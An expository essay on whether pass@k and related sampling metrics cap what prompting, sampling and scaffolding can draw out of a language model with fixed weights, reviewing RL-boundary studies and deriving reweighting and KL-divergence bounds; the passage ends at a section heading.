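# Whether pass@k and other sampling metrics bound what elicitation can achieve on a fixed model

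## What do pass@k and elicitation mean when the weights are fixed?

Pass@k is the probability that a language model solves a problem in at least one of k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the measure its usual form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

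Elicitation is any attempt to get better performance from a model than its default use shows, for example by rewording the question or letting the model run code. The Codex figures suggest that a hundred plain attempts bring out abilities that one attempt misses. Perhaps a few thousand would bring out nearly everything, and no prompt could add more. Some researchers read pass@k at large k as such a limit. Whether they are right depends on what a person changes while the model stays the same.

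### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying them along the way gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

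π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of an exact text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 400-token answer a probability of 99%, that exact answer has a probability of only about 1.8%. A model can therefore be likely to answer correctly even when every individual wording of a correct answer is unlikely.

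A verifier determines which answers count as correct. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write it as a function V(x, y) that equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The HumanEval benchmark by Chen and colleagues uses unit tests, an average of 7.7 for each of its 164 hand-written problems. In mathematics the verifier usually compares only the final answer with a known one, so lucky guesses can pass. Yue and colleagues read the answers that passed on 25 school-level problems that a model rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one answer with sound reasoning.

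The probability that one attempt succeeds, pass@1, is then the total probability of all the answers that the verifier accepts:

p = Σ π(y | x) · V(x, y), summed over every possible answer y.

This p has a definite value before anyone draws a sample. In the special case of an image-labelling task, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes pass@k exactly, because the correct answer is a single label and the model assigns it a probability directly. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, there are far too many acceptable texts to add up their probabilities, so sampling is the only practical way to estimate p.

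### What can change while the weights do not

A fixed, or frozen, model is one whose weights don't change. Everything else about the run is its configuration: the prompt, the sampling settings, any changes to the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it generates), and the scaffold, a program around the model that calls it repeatedly, stores results or gives it tools.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, and every technique it lists in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* can be used without changing the weights. The techniques include prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind,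 defines elicitation more broadly and includes finetuning, which changes the weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choice among solutions, and better data for finetuning. These categories don't cleanly separate methods that change the weights from those that don't, since some of the tool methods also involve a little training.

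The Google DeepMind paper also remarks that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so evaluators have no clear stopping point. A large enough pass@k would give them one if it capped what elicitation could reach.

A measured pass@k depends on the configuration, such as the temperature and prompt, as well as the model. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over tokens when it is high and concentrates it on the most likely ones when it is low. With the same weights, a model with 679 million parameters had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. The default configuration is whichever one produced the baseline figure, and it can include little help for the model. For example, Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of the prompts for their base models (models after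 pretraining, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning).

### From one attempt to k attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence, for one problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out, one computes this for each problem and then takes the mean. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

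| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Middling problem | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Hard problem | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Mean of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The order matters here because pass@10 has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the mean pass@1 of 36% into the formula would give a pass@10 of about 99%, when the true mean is 63%. The true mean is lower because extra attempts add almost nothing on an easy problem that is already almost certain to be solved, and the hard one needs hundreds of attempts.

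Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares a model that solves three problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 to one that solves them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model has a higher mean pass@1, at 53% against 13%, but the second has a higher mean pass@100, at more than 99% against about 70%.

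The formula requires independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this condition explicitly because some evaluations break it by counting the test cases of one submission as separate attempts. An attempt that builds on the error message from the previous attempt is not independent either, and a program that works that way is a scaffold. Coordinated draws can be more likely than independent ones to include a success, without changing pass@1. If p = 1/k, at least one of k independent draws succeeds about 63% of the time. By the bound in *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), if no two draws ever succeeded together, one would always succeed.

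### Estimating pass@k from samples

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples for a problem, count the c that the verifier accepts, and estimate. Chen and colleagues use

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no success.

Suppose a model makes five attempts, two succeed, and we want to estimate pass@2. The five attempts form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs, of which C(3, 2) = 3 contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

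The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. This is because every group of k attempts has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing no success, so the expected fraction of groups with no success is also (1 − p)^k.

A more obvious method is to substitute c/n for p in the formula, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 in the example. Chen and colleagues show that this method underestimates pass@k on average, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The method is equivalent to drawing the k attempts with replacement from the pool of n, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

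They drew 200 samples per problem and reported k up to 100. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves, from a theorem of Kolmogorov's, that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when the number of samples, n, is smaller than k. Even with enough samples, the estimate for a single problem is coarse. With n = 200, one success puts the estimate of pass@100 at 0.5, and no success puts it at 0.

Some papers define pass@k slightly differently, as 1 if any of the k samples drawn for a problem succeeded and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values over a benchmark is the coverage at k attempts.

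### The equivalent number of attempts

Elicitation usually aims to raise the success rate of one attempt, and pass@k describes many. To compare them, ask how many default attempts would do as well as one elicited attempt. If a default attempt succeeds with probability p and an elicited one with probability q, the equivalent number of attempts is the k at which 1 − (1 − p)^k equals q:

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

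With p = 2% and q = 30% this is 17.7. Seventeen default attempts succeed at least once 29.1% of the time and eighteen do so 30.5% of the time, so about 18 default attempts match one elicited attempt. The number climbs steeply as the default rate falls:

| Default success rate | Default attempts to match an elicited rate of 30% | Default attempts to match an elicited rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 18 | about 114 |
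| 0.1% | about 360 | about 2,300 |
| 0.0001% | about 360,000 | about 2.3 million |
| 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

Davidson and colleagues use a similar measure, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

The equivalent number counts attempts, not cost. Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning costs about 10 times as much to run as a plain answer, and that one agent scaffold costs about 80 times as much. If a scaffold costs 80 times as much as a default attempt and matches 18 of them, anyone with a verifier would spend less by sampling 18 default attempts. Someone without a verifier may still want the scaffold, because 18 answers are of little use to someone who can't tell which is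 right.

### Fewer attempts, or new problems

Mean pass@1 can rise because the model solves the same problems more reliably or because it starts solving problems it had almost no chance of solving before. Suppose that, out of ten problems, the default configuration solves each of five with probability 20% per attempt and has no realistic chance on the other five, so mean pass@1 is 10%. A new prompt that raises the first five to 80% brings the mean to 40%. A different prompt that leaves the first five at 20% and raises the other five to 60% also brings the mean to 40%.

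Even the equivalent number of attempts, when calculated from the benchmark average, is about 7 for both prompts. But one prompt only reduces the number of attempts needed on problems the default configuration could already solve, while the other solves problems that the default configuration would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Pass@50 distinguishes the two prompts. It is about 50% under the first, the same as by default, and nearly 100% under the second.

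Published results often have the first shape. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports three rounds of self-improvement training on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On a set of logic puzzles, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training changes the weights, so this result is not evidence about elicitation on a fixed model, but it shows the pattern to look for. A flat average is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can start solving some problems and stop solving as many others. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) avoids this problem by including only questions that the base model failed on every attempt within a realistic sampling budget, so any later success is on a problem the base model had not been observed to solve.

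The definition needs a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Practically every problem therefore has a p above zero, and the limit determines whether elicitation has saved attempts or solved a new problem. Yue and colleagues regard 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic.

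### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that pass@k limits elicitation can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The selection claim is that pass@k limits any choice among k samples. If someone draws k answers and submits one, it can be right only if at least one of the k is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the unit tests. With 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, this oracle solved 77.5% of HumanEval. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single sample.

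According to the reweighting claim, pass@k limits any elicitation that only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. How large k must be for this limit to hold depends on how strong the reweighting is.

The configuration claim, which is much broader, is that pass@k measured in the default configuration limits what the same weights can do under every prompt, sampling method, activation change and scaffold. Few researchers state this outright, but common descriptions of the metric suggest it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, report pass@64 as a measure of a model's "upper-bound capability". *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists in the model's output distribution, but goes only to k = 8. A model that solves a problem 2% of the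 time would fail all eight attempts 85% of the time.

The larger difficulty is that "the model's output distribution" is ambiguous, because a model has a different distribution for each prompt and each change to its activations. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not relate p in one configuration to p in another, so the configuration claim, unlike the selection claim, needs experiments to support it.

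## Why is pass@k with many samples read as a model's limit?

This reading grew out of a practical question about how far cheap models get with more attempts. To answer it, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*. On MATH, a set of competition questions, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, an even smaller Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems with 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because they had seen little code in training.

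When Brown and colleagues called coverage (pass@k) an upper bound, they meant a bound on the accuracy of choosing among the samples. As Llama's coverage of MATH rose to 98.44%, the largest accuracy gain from majority voting or a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

"Large Language Monkeys" doesn't treat coverage as the most a model could do. It notes that practically any model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. If the curve it fits to coverage c, log c ≈ a·k^b, rises with k at all, it has no ceiling below 100%. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt and settings, and the researchers expected better results from more varied attempts, feedback from tests and access to earlier tries.

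### From coverage to a "reasoning boundary"

Yue and colleagues used the same measurement to test whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model to solve new problems. In the kind of RL they studied, the model generates several answers to each training problem, a verifier marks them, and an update makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. This raises average accuracy, but it could do so without enabling the model to solve anything new. So they treated coverage at large k as the model's reasoning boundary. If RL adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model misses even after many attempts.

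They compared models before and after RL on three kinds of task:

| Task | Models before RL | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

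Only the mathematics rows start from true base models. The programming and image models had already had instruction tuning or similar training.

Each main comparison used the same settings for the base model and the RL-trained model. The temperature was 0.6, answers could run to 16,384 tokens, and top-p sampling dropped the least likely tokens, roughly the last 5% of the probability at each step. Both models also received the same prompt, either the one from RL training or the benchmark's default. The prompts contained no worked examples, which might have affected the base model's reasoning and made the comparison less clear.

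### The crossing curves

The RL-trained models are ahead with one attempt, but as k grows into the tens or hundreds, the base models catch up and usually pass them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model leads its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other RL-trained models are known for their strength on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. They start nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that set but fall behind as k grows.

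Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer RL run. Omni-MATH here means a held-out part of the problem set they trained on:

| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| RL, step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| RL, step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
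| RL, step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

More training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256, but the base model isn't ahead on every benchmark. On MATH500, the trained model is a point above it at step 150, and all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared reached a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. These leads are one to six problems out of 500, so the trained models are better described as about equal to the base model than as bounded by it.

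On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

### Did the base model already contain the solutions?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also asked how likely the base model finds the RL-trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

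exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | everything before it) ).

Perplexity is 1 when a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less probable under the model. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and from the RL-trained model. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers. They concluded that the RL-trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model.

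Two problems are weak evidence for that. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide one unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one token that the base model gives a probability of 0.1%. That token raises the answer's perplexity by only 0.7% compared with a token with probability 1, yet the base model would produce it only about once in a thousand tries. Comparing the two models token by token could find such a step.

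Distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger teacher model, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its pass@k curve lies well above the base model's throughout. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation adds new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RL works with patterns the base model already has.

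*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset twice, once by imitation of solutions and once by RL. On Minerva, the RL version did better with one attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the base model reached 63.2%, the imitation version 66.9% and the RL version 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, imitation never reduced coverage overall, while RL reduced it on four and raised it on two. So the base model's pass@256 did not limit what training in general could achieve, and even RL sometimes exceeded it.

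### Lucky guesses

Verifiers in mathematics rarely check the reasoning, so guessing becomes a serious problem when a model gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on AIME still needs some check of the reasoning.

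Brown and colleagues graded 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and found sound reasoning in more than 90%. Three of the remaining answers were to a problem whose official answer was wrong. Yue and colleagues concentrated on the hardest problems their models could solve, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, they found valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model.

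GSM8K is easy, so they repeated the check on AIME 2024. They asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right that way, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these at a rate below 5%. One of the seven was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a valid chain of thought. This supports their reading, but on very few problems. For programming, they relied on unit tests, which are much harder to pass by chance.

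In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for this question. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought (CoT) and the answer are correct. They estimate it with the usual pass@k formula, using this stricter count of successes.

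They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on MATH500 and AMC 2023, since the base model solves most of those problems properly within a few tries. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement.

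Their explanation is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average, even though nobody checks the reasoning during training. They admit this can fail when a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers.

The main weakness is the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer, tried three rules for combining its verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The judge could still raise the base model's score by wrongly accepting a lucky guess, or lower it by rejecting a terse but valid solution. Wen and colleagues also tested only one pair of models.

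If Wen and colleagues are right, a high pass@k overstates what a model can solve by reasoning. It may still be a safe ceiling on final-answer scores, but only because correct guesses inflate it. Counting only answers reached through valid reasoning gives a lower ceiling, which elicitation could more easily exceed.

### Can training go past the boundary?

In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues published ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL, as evidence that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's limits. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team thinks earlier RL runs may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had explored much.

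Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared the ProRL models question by question with their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model. Across 3,404 questions, mostly with a thousand or more attempts at each, the first ProRL model solved 36 that the starting model missed and missed 163 that the starting model solved. For the second ProRL model, the figures were 48 and 175.

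Some gains were real, and they were concentrated in particular puzzles. On three tasks, including a graph-colouring task, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. On another set of graph-colouring problems, it raised the one-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. Some questions are counted as gains or losses by chance, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand tries may or may not solve it in a given run. Still, losses outnumbered gains for every model Wu and colleagues tested.

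*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Ordinary RL updates the model by comparing a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the answers fail. To address this, the method first draws 256 samples per problem to find the problems the model can barely solve or can't solve. It then trains the model on a few solutions to such problems from a teacher model before applying RL. It repeats these steps for three rounds.

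Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the untrained models had failed on 538 problems in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of those, but failed on 38 that the untrained models had solved.

Each round adds between 20 and 43 teacher-written solutions, so the method combines RL with a little distillation and isn't a case of RL alone getting past the boundary. This is consistent with *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which argues that RL without exploration from outside can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model's distribution already contains.

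Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RL, without a teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. Either RL greatly expanded the model's abilities, or 12.2% was a poor estimate of what it could do before RL.

The baseline may be artificially low. Another of Cai and colleagues' starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, although Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge competition-level reasoning. Something in the set-up may have lowered its score, such as a limit on answer length that cut its reasoning short. Cai and colleagues state neither the length limit nor the temperature. If the set-up did lower the scores, part of the gain came from teaching the models to cope with that configuration, and a different configuration might have produced the same part of the gain without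 training.

### What follows for a fixed model

Yue and colleagues compared two sets of weights under one prompt, π_base(y | x) and π_RL(y | x). Studying elicitation on a fixed model means comparing π_base(y | x) with π_base(y | x′), where x′ is a different prompt for the same problem, or the same prompt with different sampling, activations or scaffold. The debate offers only a little evidence on this second comparison, all of it about sampling. Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0, while the RL-trained model did slightly better at large k when they raised its temperature from 0.6. None of the pass@k curves shows what the same weights do under a different prompt, activation change or scaffold.

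One could still try to argue that if RL can't get a model past its base pass@k, a prompt can't either, because changing the weights is a more powerful intervention than changing the prompt.

RL of this kind learns only from answers that the model already produces under the training prompt, so it has nothing to learn from when none of them succeed. Its failure to solve new problems could come from this missing signal, and would then be weak evidence about what the weights can do. A prompt doesn't depend on the model's earlier successes, because it can supply a worked example, a useful fact or a suggested method. The teacher's solutions gave similar help in distillation, though a prompted model has to use that help without any training. The RL-trained models also often scored below their base models at large k, so RL was not finding the best coverage these models could reach. Yue and colleagues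 limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that training with many turns of interaction might do better.

A prompt that produced a jump in pass@1 like the one on the graph-colouring problems might only be reducing the number of attempts the model needs to solve problems it could already solve.

The base models' curves might also have been higher with a different prompt. Yue and colleagues observed that, without worked examples, base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers and get past this only through repeated sampling. Worked examples are the common remedy. They might only have saved the base models some wasted attempts, or they might also have raised the curve at k = 1,024. It is impossible to tell which without a run that included them.

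## When does pass@k bound elicitation as a matter of mathematics?

Some limits on elicitation follow from the default success rate without further experiments, given an assumption about how much the elicited answers can differ from the default ones. In the simplest case, elicitation only selects among the default answers.

### Choosing among finished answers

Draw k independent answers in the default configuration and let some rule return one of them. The rule can be a majority vote, a scoring model, a human expert or the model judging its own work. Whenever the returned answer is right, at least one of the k answers was right, so

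P(the returned answer is right) ≤ P(at least one of the k is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The right-hand side is pass@k, which a perfect verifier reaches exactly because it returns a correct answer whenever the samples contain one. The inequality holds for each problem and therefore for the average over a benchmark. It also holds if sampling stops at the first answer that looks good, since drawing the remaining answers and ignoring them would not change the result.

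For pass@k to be a bound, k must count every answer the selection rule examined. A method that drafts 50 answers and submits one can beat pass@10, but it can't beat pass@50.

The proof also holds only if the rule returns a finished default answer. A program that merges two half-right answers, or one that selects unfinished answers and continues from them, returns a text that was never among the k. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampler of the second kind, which extends several answers in parallel, duplicates those with the best scores and drops others.

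Selecting among unfinished answers can raise the success rate substantially. Suppose a solution takes two steps, the model gets each step right 10% of the time, and someone can check each step. Ten complete attempts include a right one 9.6% of the time. Trying ten first steps, keeping a right one, and then trying ten second steps takes about the same compute and succeeds 42% of the time.

### Making some answers more likely

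Now let the elicited configuration have its own distribution over answers, π′(y | x), and suppose that no answer is more than M times as likely as before:

π′(y | x) ≤ M · π(y | x) for every answer y.

Summing this inequality over the correct answers gives q ≤ M · p, where q is the elicited success rate and p is the default rate. If elicitation makes no answer more than ten times as likely, a model that succeeds 2% of the time by default can succeed at most 20% of the time.

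The same cap limits how many default attempts are needed to match the success rate of one elicited attempt. Since p is at least q/M, this number is at most M × (−ln(1 − q)/q). That is about 1.4 × M for an elicited rate of 50%, 2 × M for 80% and 4.7 × M for 99%.

Rejection sampling shows why M matters. It draws an answer y from the default configuration and keeps it with probability π′(y | x) / (M · π(y | x)), which the cap guarantees is at most 1. The kept answers follow the elicited distribution exactly, and each takes M draws on average. So anyone who can compute both probabilities can imitate the elicited configuration by sampling from the default one.

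Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call the smallest such M the uniform coverage coefficient. They study best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. In their guarantee, the loss from drawing too few answers shrinks like e^(−N/M), so a modest multiple of M draws is enough to make this loss small.

Choosing among k answers is a reweighting with M = k, because the chance that a particular answer appears in k draws is at most k times its probability in one draw. Caps multiply when someone combines methods. If a change makes no answer more than 5 times as likely, then picking the best of 20 answers after that change makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it was by default.

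Power sampling also reweights the model's answers. Azizi and colleagues define it as sampling whole answers in proportion to π(y | x)^α, with α above 1. At α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. If the most likely answer has probability m, the normalising sum is at least m^α. No answer's probability can then grow by more than a factor of m^(α−1) / m^α, so M is at most 1/m.

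Whether that cap is useful depends on answer length. For a 400-token answer at 99% per token, m is about 1.8% and M is at most about 56. At 90% per token, m is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the cap is too loose to be useful.

Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens and renormalises the probabilities at every token, while power sampling normalises once, over complete answers. Suppose a model opens with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time it opens with B, which it always continues the same way. With α = 2, power sampling produces B about 82% of the time, because B leads to the single most likely answer. The matching temperature of 0.5 produces B only 31% of the time.

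### Forcing an opening

A forced opening is the case where the cap is easiest to compute. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, write the probability of an opening c and a continuation y as

π(c, y | x) = π(c | x) × π(y | x, c).

When the model runs freely, it sometimes writes c of its own accord and then continues exactly as it would if c had been forced. Ignoring its successes after every other opening leaves a lower bound:

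default success ≥ P(opening) × success after the opening.

If a model writes a certain opening 10% of the time and succeeds 80% of the time after it, its default success rate is at least 8%. The chance that at least one of twenty default attempts succeeds is then at least 1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%, slightly above the 80% for one attempt with the opening forced. Here M is 1/P(opening), or 10.

The bound weakens quickly as the forced opening gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about one in a million. If someone forces the entire correct solution, success rises to 100%, and the bound implies only that the default success rate is at least the probability of that solution. So M grows with the amount of help in the forced text, whether or not the model needed it.

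Even a one-word opening can have a very large M. Wang and colleagues retrained a model on data in which "chicken" replaced "okay", and the probability of the model opening with "Okay" fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Forcing that opening still gave 38.3% accuracy on competition mathematics. The forced-opening bound therefore guarantees a default success rate of only about 2 in 10 million on a typical problem. The true rate could be far higher, because other openings also lead to right answers. Forcing "Chicken", for example, worked almost as well as forcing "Okay".

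### An average instead of a cap

One answer that becomes a million times as likely forces M up to a million, even if the model almost never gives that answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by averaging over the answers that the elicited configuration gives:

KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(y | x) · ln( π′(y | x) / π(y | x) ).

It is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

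The data-processing inequality says that KL divergence can't rise when one replaces each answer by something computed from it. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states it for any event, and here the event is that the verifier accepts the answer. Replacing every answer by "right" or "wrong" gives

KL(π′ ‖ π) ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This also follows directly from the KL sum. The right answers have total probability p by default and q after elicitation. Their part of the sum is smallest when their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor, q/p, which gives q · ln(q/p). The second term comes from the wrong answers in the same way.

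For a rise from 0.1% to 50%, the bound is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999) = 2.76 nats. Other cases work out as follows:

| Default success rate | Least KL divergence to reach 50% | Least KL divergence to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.27 nats | 3.20 nats |
| 0.1% | 2.76 nats | 5.89 nats |
| 0.0001% | 6.21 nats | 12.1 nats |
| 0 | no finite amount | no finite amount |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same inequality to explain why training on rare successes pushes a model far from where it started. If the default success rate is 1/N, the minimum divergence is roughly q · ln N minus a constant. Reaching 50% on a problem that the default model solves a thousand times less often therefore takes only about 3.5 more nats.

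These amounts are small for a long answer. KL divergence adds up across tokens, so 2.76 nats over 400 tokens is an average of 0.007 nats per token. The inequality therefore allows a configuration that changes each token's probabilities only slightly to take a model from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time. Even a total of one nat allows a rise from 0.1% to about 22%.

Choosing among 693 default answers with a perfect verifier attains the minimum. It raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50% and changes only the proportions of right and wrong answers, so the KL divergence from the default distribution is exactly 2.76 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a general ceiling of ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling, which is 5.54 nats here. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the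 same ceiling and extends it to Rényi divergences, which range from KL divergence to the logarithm of M. For the logarithm of M, the ceiling is ln n, which agrees with the cap of n found above.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a simpler limit, which is that the gain in average reward can't grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence. In the standard form of that result, Pinsker's inequality, the success rate can rise by at most √(KL/2), or 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats. At the same divergence, the earlier inequality limits a model that starts at 0.1% to a final rate of about 3.7%, so the square-root version is a poor choice for rare successes.

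The bound is also much weaker when computed from a benchmark average. The two prompts discussed earlier each raised mean success on ten problems from 10% to 40%. From the averages alone, the minimum is 0.31 nats. One prompt took five problems from 20% to 80%, which needs 0.42 nats per problem when averaged over all ten. The other took five nearly hopeless problems to 60%. If their default success rate was one in a million, that needs an average of 3.8 nats per problem, about nine times as much as the first prompt.

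An average also bounds the number of default attempts less tightly than a cap does. Suppose an elicited configuration succeeds half the time. If no answer has become more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely, about 205 default attempts are enough to match it. If we know only that the KL divergence is 5 nats, matching it could take about 61,000 attempts, because the right answers may have become far more than 148 times as likely.

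### How much of the distribution has moved far?

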